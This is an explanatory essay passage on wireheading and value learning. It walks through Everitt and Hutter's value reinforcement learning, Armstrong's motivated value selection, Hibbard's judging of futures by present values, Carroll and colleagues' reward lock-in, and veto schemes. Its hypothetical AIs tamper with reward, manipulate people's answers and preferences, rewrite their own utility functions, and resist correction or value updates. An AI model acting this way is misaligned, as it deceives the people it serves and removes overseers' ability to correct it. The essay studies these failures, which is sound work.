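In all the tests so far, the score is the thing to maximise. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes value reinforcement learning as an alternative to ordinary reinforcement learning. The AI treats a reward as evidence about a utility function it cannot see, and it tries to maximise that function.

In Ruta's case, the reward is her rating and the hidden function is what she really values. The AI starts with several candidate functions and a probability for each. Here are two, with invented numbers.

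| Candidate utility function | Roof mended | Ruta drugged | Initial probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruta cares how her life goes | 8 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Ruta cares only how she feels | 8 | 10 | 0.1 |

When the AI hears a rating, it discards every function that would have given a different number and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The value of an action a is

V(a) = sum of B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s), over every state s, rating r and function u

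B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability that the AI then hears the rating r. C(u | s, r) is the probability the AI gives to the function u after hearing that rating, and u(s) is how good the state is according to u.

On its own, the formula doesn't prevent wireheading. Suppose the AI is certain that a drugged Ruta will say "ten". Only the second function gives the drugged state a 10, so the AI expects to become certain that Ruta cares only how she feels, and it values the drug at 10. Mending the roof is worth only 8, so the AI would drug her and then treat her answer as proof that she wanted the drug. Everitt and Hutter prove that this happens in general, because without a further restriction V(a) always equals the expected reward.

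They therefore restrict which actions the AI may consider. Let C(r | s) be the total initial probability of the functions that give state s the value r. An action is allowed only if, for every state it might lead to and every possible rating,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

The ratings the AI predicts it will hear must match the ratings it would expect if they reported true value. For the drug, it predicts a 10 with probability 1, but it gives only a 0.1 probability to a drugged life being worth 10. These probabilities differ, so the drug isn't allowed. For the roof, the AI predicts an 8 with probability 1, and a mended roof is worth 8 under both functions, so the AI may mend it.

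For allowed actions, the value simplifies to

V(a) = sum of B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s), over every state s and function u

where C(u) is the initial probability of u. The rating has dropped out, so the AI gains nothing by raising it.

The AI can still learn from Ruta's answers. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk inside, but seeing milk should. Similarly, if the AI thinks choir practice is equally likely to be worth 9 or 3 to Ruta, and expects her to say 9 or 3 with equal probability, it may take her there and learn from her answer.

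Unlike a list of bans, the restriction doesn't depend on naming heroin, electrodes or opiates, so an AI can't get round it by inventing another drug. Everitt and Hutter also tested it in a toy model with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four conditions of the reward signal: accurate, reversed in sign, stuck at its lowest value, or stuck at its highest. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state where the signal was stuck at its highest value. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with an accurate signal.

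The toy model contained no people, however, and applying the idea to people requires an extra step. In Everitt and Hutter's set-up, an evaluator judges the world correctly and the AI interferes with the signal the evaluator sends. A drug changes the evaluator. Africa and Ting distinguish tampering with a measurement from exploiting a measurement of the wrong thing, and drugging Ruta can look like either, because she is both the person whose life matters and the instrument that measures it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats hedonic drugs as a way for people to raise their own reward directly. To use the restriction, a designer has to decide that a drugged Ruta's "ten" is a false reading, which can't be derived from the mathematics.

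The 0.9 probability that kept Ruta off the drug was only the designer's opinion. Everitt and Hutter suggest instead working out the probabilities from a few states in which the reward is known to be accurate. Two well-chosen states were enough for the ten candidate functions in their toy model. But most of Ruta's ratings from ordinary days, when nobody had tampered with her, don't distinguish between her two candidate functions, because things that go well usually feel good too. Both functions give the mended roof an 8, for example.

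One especially awkward candidate is a function that makes a life worth whatever the person says it is worth. Everitt and Hutter point out that such a function agrees with every reward, tampered or not, so no evidence will ever count against it. If the designer gave it all the initial probability, the drug would pass the test. They think it may be enough to give such functions very little initial probability, which again leaves the choice to the designer.

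The rule may also be too strict. People give slightly higher ratings when the sun is out, so the rule could forbid a picnic on a fine day, along with the drug, because the match isn't exact. Everitt and Hutter leave open how approximate the match can be. Their theorem also covers only a single action and a single reward, whereas Dolores's judge plans for years and collects ratings throughout.

### Steering the answers

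An AI that learns values from people's answers may have a reason to influence those answers, even if it never touches anyone's brain. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, called this problem motivated value selection. Such an AI already has some values while it learns others, and it can predict what people will say. It could choose whom to ask, or wait until people were tired. It could also use ambiguous words, leading questions or, in extreme cases, bribes and threats.

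Suppose the AI has to find out whether Ruta would accept an implant that makes her permanently happy. It could wait until she has a toothache and ask if she would like never to suffer again. Or it could ask her, on a good day, if she would like to stay cheerful at her daughter's funeral. Both questions are about the same implant, and neither contains a lie. Giving Ruta full information doesn't stop the framing from influencing her answer, because someone has to choose which facts she hears first.

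Armstrong shows where the incentive comes from with an example named after an Eddie Izzard sketch, "Cake or Death". An AI thinks it equally likely that baking cakes is right and that killing people is right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it has worked out that its programmers will say cake is right if it asks them. If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it can cause three deaths and score 1.5, since its uncertainty halves the value of each death, so it doesn't ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, asking would score 3 and not asking 1.5, and it would go to some trouble to get an answer.

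The AI knows what the answer will be but hasn't yet changed its values to match. Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics". For every action a and every candidate utility function u,

expected probability that u is right, after a = present probability that u is right

If an AI satisfied this condition and knew the programmers would say "cake", it would already be sure that cake was right, so it would gain nothing by avoiding the question. Everitt and Hutter based their restriction on this idea.

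Armstrong found a gap in his own condition. Suppose that before the AI has to act, it will learn which option is easy, meaning that it can produce three of that option instead of one. A reliable source is ready to tell it that the right option is the hard one. Hearing this would leave cake and death equally likely to be right, so the condition holds. But the AI's expected score is 1.5 if it doesn't hear this and 1 if it does, so it has a reason not to listen. Something similar could happen with Ruta if what she values most also takes the most work.

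To close the gap, Armstrong requires the condition to hold given any fact. He adds that it isn't clear how to build an AI that satisfies this, or whether the requirement is too strong to be useful.

He also offers a rougher method that makes the AI indifferent to changes in its values. When it switches from a utility function u to another, v, its new utility is

v − (what it expected to get from v) + (what it expected to get from u by not switching)

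Suppose the AI expects 8 from looking after Ruta's life as a whole and 10 from pleasing a Ruta who says that only pleasure matters. After the switch its utility is v − 10 + 8, so it expects 8 either way and has no reason to steer her toward the easier answer. But it also has no reason to find out what Ruta really thinks, and it may not protect the process by which it learns. It would give up any amount of what it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. Armstrong thinks the much bigger part of the problem is getting the AI to arrive at values that are good for people.

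### If pleasure is all that matters

Hedonists about well-being hold that only pleasure is good for a person in itself, and only pain is bad in itself. If they are right, a drugged Ruta who feels wonderful should score 10, as she did on the original test, and the repairs made the test less accurate.

Hedonists have a serious case. If Ruta were asked why she values friendship or a dry house, she would probably eventually mention how they make her feel. If an AI could give her the same feelings directly, a hedonist would see the house and the friends as an inefficient way of producing them. Disgust at wireheading may also be a habit suited to a world where people who sit around in bliss starve or neglect their children, and it would be less useful if machines did all the work. And severe pain seems bad because of how it feels, whatever anyone thinks about it, so it would be odd if pleasure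 weren't good for the same reason.

Engineered pleasure also need not leave people sedated and idle. *Wirehead Hedonism* argues that a future of enriched pleasure would probably be more diverse than the present, because drugs that act on dopamine tend to increase novelty-seeking. Safe, long-lasting drugs related to MDMA (ecstasy) might also make people more loving, so the pleasure needn't be selfish.

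These claims describe what engineered pleasure could be like, but an AI that maximised pleasure might not choose that version. If a motionless Ruta felt just as good and was easier to maintain, the AI would have no reason to keep her active and loving. And the woman with the pain implant didn't become more interested in other people.

The usual reply to the hedonist is that a feeling can tell Ruta what she cares about without being what she cares about. If she slips on the ladder, she wants someone to catch her, and making her feel caught isn't enough. A hedonist can answer that catching her saves her from pain and protects her future pleasures. But that answer doesn't explain why Ruta wants her daughter to pass her exam even if Ruta never finds out. Here the hedonist has to say that Ruta does want this but is wrong to think it would be good for her. This position is consistent, though many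 people will find it hard to believe, and further argument seems unlikely to move either side.

Trying wireheading wouldn't settle whether a wireheaded life is good. Someone who has never been wireheaded may not know what she is refusing, but once she has been, her approval is one of the effects of wireheading.

Hedonists have their own reason to object to Dolores's judge, because a report of pleasure isn't pleasure. The card and the vegetative patient both yield a report of "ten", and a world full of them should appall a hedonist as much as anyone else. So should a world full of people whose stimulation produces craving without enjoyment. Hedonists therefore also need a better T that detects pleasure itself, and an AI could look for ways to fool that test too.

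A designer who can't settle the argument could treat the answer as uncertain and use Everitt and Hutter's last formula. With a 10% probability that only feelings matter, the drugged life is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10, or 2.8, against 8 for the mended roof. The drugged life scores higher only if that probability is above 75%. The comparison works only if both views score lives on the same scale. If the hedonist's function could give a drugged life 1,000, that life would be worth 101.8 even at a 10% probability, and the AI would choose the drug although its designer thought hedonism was probably false.

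It seems fairer to score each person's life by that person's own view, so that a convinced hedonist can have his electrode and Ruta can keep her roof. But this gives the AI a reason to convert Ruta to hedonism, since hedonists are much easier to satisfy. A designer could remove that reason by giving any wireheaded person the score they would have had on the do-nothing baseline. The AI would then gain nothing from wireheading people or from stopping those who chose it for themselves. It would still need to recognise wireheading, though, and any variant it missed would get a full score.

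There is also a case for waiting, because people who haven't been wireheaded can choose it later, while those who have may never ask to come back, even if it was a mistake. Hedonists can fairly object that, if they are right about pleasure, Ruta loses out by waiting. On her numbers, the loss is 2.3 points a year, the difference between the drug without decline and her ordinary life.

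## Judging futures by present values

In most of the tests so far, the judge questions Ruta after the AI has had a chance to change her. The commenter who wanted the judge to apply people's own ways of valuing directly, without questioning them, used wireheading as an example. If the judge builds a model of a person as she is now and the model rejects wireheading, the judge must already have the mechanisms that lead to the rejection.

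Dolores still thought asking people was easier, but agreed that extracting their values directly would be better and faster to compute if anyone could do it. Dolores suggested starting with questions and switching to extraction later.

For wireheading, it matters more when the judge consults Ruta's values than how. Whether the judge asked a drugged Ruta or extracted her values, it would find that she loves the drug. If it asks Ruta as she is today about a future in which she is drugged, the drug can't affect her answer. The judge can also use her answers to rank the acceptable futures, whereas a veto would only rule out the others.

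### Asking today's Ruta about a later one

Hibbard worked out a design of this kind in chapter 7 of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. He starts with a judge much like Dolores's, in which modelled people score their recent experience from 0 to 1. He illustrates its flaw with a cartoon in which a machine operates on a man's brain so that the machine gets its reward whether or not it helps him.

He proposes having people at one time judge outcomes at another. The AI runs two copies of its model, one at the present and one at the end of a possible future. It turns that future into an interactive tour with pictures and sound. The model of present-day Ruta explores the tour and scores the future from 0 to 1. Because the model involves chance, the AI averages the scores she might give, weighted by probability.

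Like Dolores, Hibbard relies on asking people about their values because nobody knows how to extract them directly. He doesn't think people can write their values down either. In experiments he cites, men chose which of two photographs of women they preferred, and researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other one. Many of the men readily explained why they had chosen the photograph they had actually rejected.

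With invented scores for Ruta, the two designs compare as follows.

| Ruta's future | Scored by Ruta in that future | Scored by Ruta today |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary life that improves | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| A drug without decline | 1.00 | 0.20 |

No matter how enthusiastic the AI makes the drugged Ruta, her enthusiasm won't count in favor of the drug. If Ruta were a convinced hedonist today, she might give the drug a 1 and the AI would supply it, but then the choice would be hers.

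### Hibbard's equation

The final version of his formula, equation 7.15, scores one possible future:

u(h′, z′, hₓ) = [sum of f(u_d(hₓ)(h_d(z′))) over every person d in D] ÷ |D|

- h′ is a possible history of everything the AI does and observes, running from the past into the future.
- z′ is a detailed history of the modelled world that fits h′. The AI might observe only Ruta's roof, for example, while z′ also covers what happens under it.
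- hₓ is the history up to the moment at which people do the judging.
- D is the set of people whose values count, d is one of them, and |D| is the number of people in the set.
- h_d(z′) is person d's own experience of the world in z′.
- u_d(hₓ)(h_d(z′)) is the score from 0 to 1 that d, as she is at hₓ, gives to that experience.
- f is a function that adjusts each score before the AI averages them.

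More than one detailed history could lie behind the AI's observations, so the AI averages u over every z′ that fits h′, weighted by probability. It also sets hₓ equal to hₘ, the history up to the present, which protects Ruta from the drug. If it set hₓ equal to h′ instead, the drugged Ruta would again determine the score.

The function f rises throughout, but more and more slowly, so improving a bad life counts for more than improving a good one by the same amount. Hibbard compares this weighting to progressive taxation. He doesn't choose a particular function, but f(x) = (3x − x²)/2 is one that fits. Raising someone's score from 0.2 to 0.3 then adds 0.125 to the sum, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.065.

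Hibbard also considered scoring each future by its least satisfied person, following the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst off. But then the AI would help only that person, and could not raise the score if that person were inconsolable. Using f gives unhappy people extra weight without ignoring everyone else.

D contains only people alive now. If it also included people alive in the future being scored, the AI could raise the average by creating people who were easy to please, like the "happy monsters" that worried Dolores. Because D is fixed, creating a billion delighted people wouldn't raise the average unless people alive today wanted them to exist. Ruta's future grandchildren also have no vote, so their welfare counts only as far as she and others alive now care about it. Children already alive don't vote for themselves either, because Hibbard uses the models of their parents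 or guardians instead.

### What a tour can miss

Having today's Ruta judge possible futures stops the AI from altering the judge, but she can still be wrong about what she sees. The tour covers only a short stretch at the end of each future. Suppose it shows her laughing on a sound roof with a crowd of friends. She might give this future a 0.9 without discovering that the friends are paid to be there and a pump is making her laugh. An AI that searches millions of futures for the highest score is likely to find some that look better on a tour than they would be to live in.

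Hibbard accepts that people judge a life less accurately by seeing it than by living it. He thinks an immersive tour would still reveal a good deal about people's health, freedom and happiness, and that people on the whole would give catastrophes low scores. He seems right about catastrophes, but a well-made wireheaded life might not look like one, so the designer would still need to show Ruta the relevant facts, as in the repairs to T.

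People can also judge a future too harshly by their present values. A runner who later loses a leg and comes to love coaching would probably have given that life a low score while she could still run. An AI using her earlier values might put enormous effort into restoring her ability to run when she would now rather have help with coaching, such as a better stopwatch.

### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

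The choice between present and future values also arises for an AI that can change its own goals, where the effects of each option are easier to prove. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an AI that plays chess by typing its moves into a program. Its utility function rewards it for winning, but a bug in the program lets it type a command that replaces this function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value.

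Whether it types the command depends on how it scores the future. Write u(t) for the utility function it has at step t, and γ for the factor by which it discounts each further step. A "hedonistic" agent maximises

expected sum of γ^(k−t) × u(k+1)(history up to step k), for k = t, t+1, …

so it judges each step by the function it will have afterwards. A "realistic" agent maximises

expected sum of γ^(k−t) × u(t)(history up to step k), for k = t, t+1, …

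so it judges every step by the function it has now. It also predicts that once its function changes, it will choose different moves. An "ignorant" agent uses its present function too, but it assumes that it will go on playing as before whatever it does to itself.

Suppose that γ is 0.9, that trying to win earns an average of 0.6 per move, and that an agent which no longer cares about winning earns 0.1. At this discount, a steady reward is worth ten times what it earns per move. Counting from the next move, the agents would value their options like this:

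| Agent | Keep the function | Replace it with "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that no other policy can score higher by its standards, because the new function gives it maximum utility at every step. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses the change because it foresees that it would start losing at chess, and it judges that outcome by its current function, which rewards winning.

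Tomasik had reached a similar conclusion informally in his argument about when an agent scores its plans. Hibbard had also proved that an optimal agent would not modify itself, but his proof assumes that the agent changes only when the change is a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption and show that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, any policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. Such an agent could still hack the chess program to report wins that never happened, just as an AI built to Hibbard's design could still choose a future that merely looks good on the tour.

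Dolores's judge scores each future by the values Ruta will have in it, just as the hedonistic agent scores futures by the values it will have. Hibbard's judge uses Ruta's present values, as the realistic agent uses its own. But the ignorant agent shows that using present values isn't enough without accurate prediction. If the AI wrongly assumed that a drugged Ruta would still ring her daughter and look after her roof, today's Ruta might see little wrong with the drug.

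However, if the realistic agent's designers gave it the wrong utility function and try to correct the function, the agent will resist for the same reason it refused to type the command. Everitt and colleagues list this among the problems with realistic agents. An AI that judges everything by Ruta's present values has a similar reason to resist when Ruta changes her mind.

### Lock-in

Carroll and colleagues call this way of scoring initial reward. In their model, where a person's preferences can change at each step, it is

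Initial score = sum of R(θ(0); s(t), a(t), s(t+1)) for t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

This method changes the real-time score to use the person's starting state, θ(0), instead of her state at each step, θ(t). The score therefore evaluates every step by the values she started with, however much she changes.

This works well for the original Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Over ten steps, leaving him alone scores 100 and influencing him throughout scores −1,000. Converting him no longer raises the score, because the converted Bob's preferences don't count towards it.

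But suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts. By his standards, showing him conspiracy theories for ten steps scores 1,000, and doing nothing scores −1,000. If the AI left him alone, he would return to his original self after one step, so it keeps showing him conspiracy theories and he stays a conspiracy theorist. If he recovered and asked it to stop, it would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

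They think one common way of building AI systems could have this effect. Developers first learn what a person values and then train the AI to maximise it. In their example, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a man called Charlie while he approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. Training then teaches the chatbot to encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would soon have begun to question them. This encouragement would please him for a while without helping him.

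The same could happen to Ruta without any drug. Suppose she loves her village and today gives a future in a city flat a score of 0.2. Left alone, she might get tired of climbing ladders to fix her roof, visit a friend in town and decide to move. An AI that judged futures by today's score would have a reason to keep her roof in good repair and discourage the visit. It could do this without lying to her or making her unhappy, and she might never notice that it had kept her from reconsidering.

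### The reluctant poet

Carroll and colleagues show that an AI that judges futures by people's present values can still change their preferences. In an example they adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life.

The best policy according to Derek's initial preferences is to push him into poetry and keep him there. This changes his preferences as a side effect, although the change itself adds nothing to the AI's score. As a poet, he rates each step −10, so a hundred steps total −1,000 by his own judgement at the time, while the score under his initial preferences keeps rising. Carroll and colleagues point out that one can construct cases where there is no limit to how unhappy the later person is.

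The AI has a better case with Derek than with Bob the conspiracy theorist. Derek wanted to be a poet whether or not it made him happy, so his misery doesn't prove he was wrong. Freud preferred clear thought to comfort, and a doctor who drugged him for his own good would have overridden that preference. If Derek hates the work but still thinks it worth doing, a good friend might tell him to finish the book.

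But Derek may also have stopped thinking it is worth doing. A friend would ask him which it was and would probably stop pushing if he had lost the ambition. The initial score is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on what the later Derek thinks or feels.

A defender of present values could reply that the AI has asked Derek too narrow a question. He may want to be a poet and also want to be able to give up if he hates it after two years. If he could score whole lives, including how his preferences change along the way, the judge could take both wishes into account. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't explicitly represent such preferences about preferences, and suggest that adding them might help capture personal autonomy. Hibbard's tour could in principle include them, if it showed how people had changed as well as how they ended up.

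This reply works well for changes that people can imagine approving. Ruta can say today that if she wants to move after thinking it over, the AI should help her pack. The reply works less well for changes that would appall her now but that she would be right to make. One of Dolores's commenters compared the problem to ancient Greeks building an AI that still had their preconceptions long afterwards. A slave owner shown a future without slavery might well have given it a low score.

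The same commenter suggested that people have something more like a treasure map for finding morality than a finished one. On that view, the AI should copy the way Ruta revises her opinions, which is close to the earlier suggestion of applying her own mechanisms directly. But the conclusions she reaches depend on what she reads, whom she meets and which arguments she hears first. If the AI controls those, it can influence her conclusions without altering how she revises her opinions.

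### Keeping the values up to date

Hibbard had the same worry about his own design. He wrote that people would "regard it as a catastrophe" if AI systems ran the world to serve their old values, and asked whether anyone today would want the world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. He considered this a bigger risk than letting the AI's utility function change.

His remedy is to redefine the function periodically, perhaps at every time step. The AI moves hₘ forward to the current moment, learns a new model of the world, and consults people's current values. The set D also changes. Hibbard suggests that its existing members decide by consensus who counts as human, so that D can include new kinds of beings who deserve a say. Someone who is dead at the time of judging counts as 0 instead of dropping out of the average, which deals with Hibbard's earlier worry about deaths.

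Updating helps if people's values change for reasons that have little to do with the AI. If Ruta decides to move despite the AI's efforts, the next update will record her decision, and the AI will start looking for flats. Updating doesn't help Bob, because each update would record that he wants more conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues note that someone whose preferences the AI has locked in may express them again when it asks.

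The first set of values is easier to trust than later ones. In Hibbard's plan, the system that learns the initial model only observes. Many separate programs each talk with just one person, so none learns enough about society to manipulate it. By the second update, however, people have been living with a powerful AI that acts on their earlier answers. This invites the motivated value selection Armstrong described. Ruta's AI could make sure the roof was dry and the village fête went well just before it asked where she wanted to live.

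The AI might also try to prevent the updates. In the book, Hibbard answers that redefinition is part of the AI's design, not an action it chooses, so his proof that optimal agents don't modify themselves doesn't apply. This explains why the update happens if nothing interferes, but not why the AI wouldn't interfere. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent that learns values by changing its utility function will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

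In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard (2015) accepts that this later design poses a dilemma. The AI learns from its record which actions led to high values. If the values come from people as they were just before each action, the AI can follow changes in what people want, but it also has an incentive to make people easier to please. If all the values come from people at a single time, that incentive disappears, but the AI may try to remove the part of its design that moves this time forward.

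He chooses to follow people's changing values and to give a score of 0 to any action that raises the ratings by changing the people who give them. To find such actions, the AI scores the same events twice:

δ(n) = pv(n) − pv(i−1)

Here i is the step at which the AI acted, and n is that step or a later one. The term pv(n) is the value that people at step n give to the events since the action, averaged over time with later events discounted. The term pv(i−1) is the value that people just before the action give to the same events, so a positive δ means that people at step n rate those events more highly than they would have before the action.

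Suppose Ruta rates the drugged months 0.2 before taking the drug and 1 while on it. Then δ is 0.8, and the action scores 0. If she rates the months under a mended roof 0.8 both before and after the repair, δ is 0 and the repair keeps its score of 0.8.

Hibbard offers three versions of the rule. The strictest requires that δ is never above zero. The second requires only that its average isn't above zero, so a drug that Ruta hates at first and gradually comes to love, with δ values of −0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 at three successive steps, would pass. The third gives later steps more weight, multiplying these values by 1, 2 and 3. The total is then 0.5, which is above zero, so the drug would fail.

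All three versions also penalise good changes that last. Suppose Ruta expects little from choir practice and gives it 0.5 beforehand, then grows fond of it and gives the same evenings 0.7 from then on. The AI gets the lowest possible score, 0, for having taken her, so it would do better to leave her at home. The rule can also penalise the AI for changes it didn't cause. Ruta may rate everything more highly next year because she has retired, and comparing her ratings before and after doesn't separate this from the AI's influence.

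Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the rule would prevent the AI from altering people's values, though he thinks it may be possible to estimate the probability that it would. The zeros apply to past actions, and the AI has to generalise from them to actions it hasn't tried. Even if heroin has scored 0, the AI has to predict that a new drug with no comedown and no track record would also score 0.

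## Giving the present self a veto

Hibbard's rule checks for signs that the AI has already changed people. Dolores had proposed a check before the AI acts, in which it shows Ruta the person she would become and lets her refuse. The designer then doesn't need a test that can catch a drugged person's misleading answers, because Ruta answers before she has taken the drug.

### How the veto works

The AI makes two models of Ruta, one as she is now and one as she would be in the future it is considering. It shows the future model to the present one and asks whether the future Ruta is a valid continuation of her. If the answer is yes, the future model's ratings count as usual. If the answer is no, the judge replaces them with zero.

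Write v(i, t, F) for the answer that person i's present model gives about that person at time t in future F, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal. The judge then averages

v(i, t, F) × r(i, t, F)

instead of r(i, t, F) alone. If Ruta refuses her drugged self at all three dates, the drug without decline falls from 10 to 0, and her ordinary life wins with 7.7.

Today's Ruta has less to do under the veto than under Hibbard's design. She only accepts or rejects a future self, and the future self still supplies the rating. If she accepts a later Ruta who has grown fond of choir practice, the judge counts the later Ruta's enjoyment, even though today's Ruta expects to be bored.

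In her first post, Dolores said that a person's original model must consider every future state to be "the same person", which she expected to be very hard to formalise. She later added that there was almost certainly a better method than naively asking the question.

### Deaths, new people and past selves

If Ruta dies, there is no future self to show her, so the judge asks her present model to rate being dead. This rule can clash with the veto. Suppose she rates death at 1 out of 10 and refuses a certain future self. That self counts as 0 however contented she is, so the AI scores one point more at each date if Ruta dies than if she lives on in that condition. Yet nobody asked Ruta whether she would rather die than live that way, as some people say they would in certain conditions. She only said that the later self wasn't a valid continuation.

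Dolores's rule for new people was that an action must be best both for the living and for all foreseeable minds. She meant it to rule out the happy monsters and to stop a "Dr. Evil" from taking over the world with billions of clones of himself. The rule still allowed the AI to create ordinary people and then turn them into happy monsters. These people don't exist yet, so they have no present self to object.

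She therefore extended the veto so that a model's positive rating would count only if all its past versions, "to some grain", agreed that the current version was a valid continuation of them. The grain is how finely the judge divides a life, perhaps into one version a year or one a day. The extension protects people who start out ordinary, but it doesn't exclude a creature that is a happy monster from its first moment, because it has no earlier version that would object.

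"All past versions" of Ruta also include Ruta at six months old, who can't answer the question. Hibbard let parents and guardians answer for children, and Dolores's design would need something similar.

### The Last Judge

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) had already considered a veto for a different kind of AI. This AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and would act where the answers agreed. He asked whether the programmers should look at the result before letting the AI act on it, and whether the past should have a veto over the future at all.

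Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery was gone, but most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. He is certain that some improvement in humanity's distant future would horrify us too.

Refusing to look is also dangerous. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes ancient Greeks who build such an AI. They would be horrified to see a future with no glorious deaths in combat, but if they refuse on principle to look, a mistake in their program may turn the world into paperclips.

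Yudkowsky's possible compromise is a Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who looks at the outcome and answers only yes or no. Arbital suggests that after a no, the programmers should learn nothing else about what the judge saw. For example, the judge might volunteer to sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no.

The answer is so short because Yudkowsky wants people to be able to stop the project without steering it. If programmers could correct the details, they would be imposing their own values on everyone, but stopping the project leaves humanity where it was. Someone who can keep saying no until a suitable outcome appears is still steering, though. Choosing one of n outcomes takes log₂ n bits of influence, which is about 1.6 bits for three outcomes and 4 bits for sixteen. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts, and he calls a team that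 needs more incompetent. He thinks that a team whose first attempt fails should rethink its whole strategy before trying again.

| | Dolores's veto | Last Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The AI's model of each person | One chosen person |
| What they judge | Their own future self | The outcome for everyone |
| How often | For every future the AI considers | Once, or a few times at most |
| Effect of a refusal | That person's rating becomes zero | The AI does not go ahead |

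Yudkowsky also describes a veto that future selves hold over the present. The AI predicts what people would think after a great deal of growth, and gives these predicted selves much more power to stop things than to start them. For example, the AI might predict that they would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. This may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes that exist.

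This kind of veto might have helped Derek, the reluctant poet, because his later self hated the life his earlier self had chosen. It would protect Ruta from the drug only if the AI consulted a future self who had become wiser without taking the drug.

### What the veto stops

The veto works well against the most grotesque futures. Almost nobody would accept a printed card, or a patient in a vegetative state who announces his happiness, as a continuation of themselves. When a commenter raised the example of the patient, Dolores answered that it could happen only if everyone looked at the happy monster and agreed that it spoke for them.

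The veto would probably also stop some less bizarre futures. If the woman with the electrode in her thalamus had seen in advance that she would neglect her children and wear a sore into her finger, she would surely have refused. The original Bob would refuse to become a conspiracy theorist. The veto is a big improvement on patching T because nobody has to list the forbidden drugs or describe a good life.

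People who want wireheading can still have it. A convinced hedonist would accept the blissful person he would become, and it isn't obvious that anyone should stop him.

Whether the veto stops deception depends on what the AI shows the present self. Dolores wrote in one place that the present model should look at "that future", and in another that the AI would show it "this other model". Suppose that Ruta sees only the other model, and that the future is Nozick's tank. The Ruta in the tank has the same memories, loves her daughter and still hates ladders. She is a very good continuation of today's Ruta, but she is wrong about where she is, and today's Ruta can object to that only if the AI also shows her the tank.

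### What counts as a continuation

A commenter called Nisan thought that the whole safeguard depended on the phrase "valid continuation" and that the phrase had no clear meaning. He thought the idea was hard to formalise because it was confused. In his view, a designer who asked a model whether the future self was a valid continuation might as well ask whether it was a "wakalix", a nonsense word.

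Dolores replied that she couldn't define a valid continuation for today's people, let alone for all future societies, so each model should decide for itself. Leaving the decision to each model is a reasonable way to handle disagreement about the answer, but it doesn't help people who don't know what they are being asked to decide.

Her wording contains at least three objections that the present self might make to a future one: that it isn't the same person, that the present self doesn't want to become it, and that it doesn't speak for the present self. Someone could raise one of these without the others. Suppose the AI shows Ruta a future in which she is ninety and has severe dementia. She might say that she doesn't want to become that woman, but that the woman is still her and she would want someone to keep her warm. If the judge treats this as a refusal, Ruta's ratings at ninety count as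 zero whether her nurse is kind or cruel, so her score gives the AI no reason to prefer the kind nurse.

The best defence of Dolores is that a vague question can still have clear answers. Yudkowsky makes a similar point with Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. Fred may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he still wouldn't want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips. In the same way, Ruta can refuse to become a card without having a theory of personal identity.

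This defence works for the cases of the cards and the vegetative patient. It is weaker for a Ruta who is busy, affectionate and permanently cheerful, because her present self might accept or refuse this outcome depending on how she interpreted the question. An AI that searches for high ratings has an incentive to look for such cases.

A designer could avoid mentioning continuations and ask, "Do you want the AI to turn you into this person?" That question is clearer, but to answer it Ruta would have to judge the other person's values. Dolores had hoped to avoid this, and had said the check involved no value judgments.

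### The racist's veto

Nisan argued that Ruta couldn't avoid it, because if she may refuse a wireheaded self on the grounds that she doesn't want to be wireheaded, then a racist may refuse a non-racist self on the grounds that he doesn't want to stop being racist. If the check ignores values, it needs some other criterion. Nisan considered core personality traits but expected those to change too, and said that he would be very different in 200 years.

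If the veto ignored changes in values, it would also let through many of the futures it should stop. An AI could leave Ruta's memory and manner alone and change only what she cares about, so that she no longer minds whether her friends are paid or her daughter is alive. That change may be the only thing her present self could object to.

Dolores accepted that the racist could use his veto. She asked whether Nisan would rather build our own morality into the machine, so that it ignored the parts of people's personalities that we dislike. Her reply is serious because someone would have to decide which vetoes counted, and programmers in 1800 might have discounted the veto of anyone who approved of interracial marriage. A rule that protects only people with good values also does little for people whose values the programmers have misjudged.

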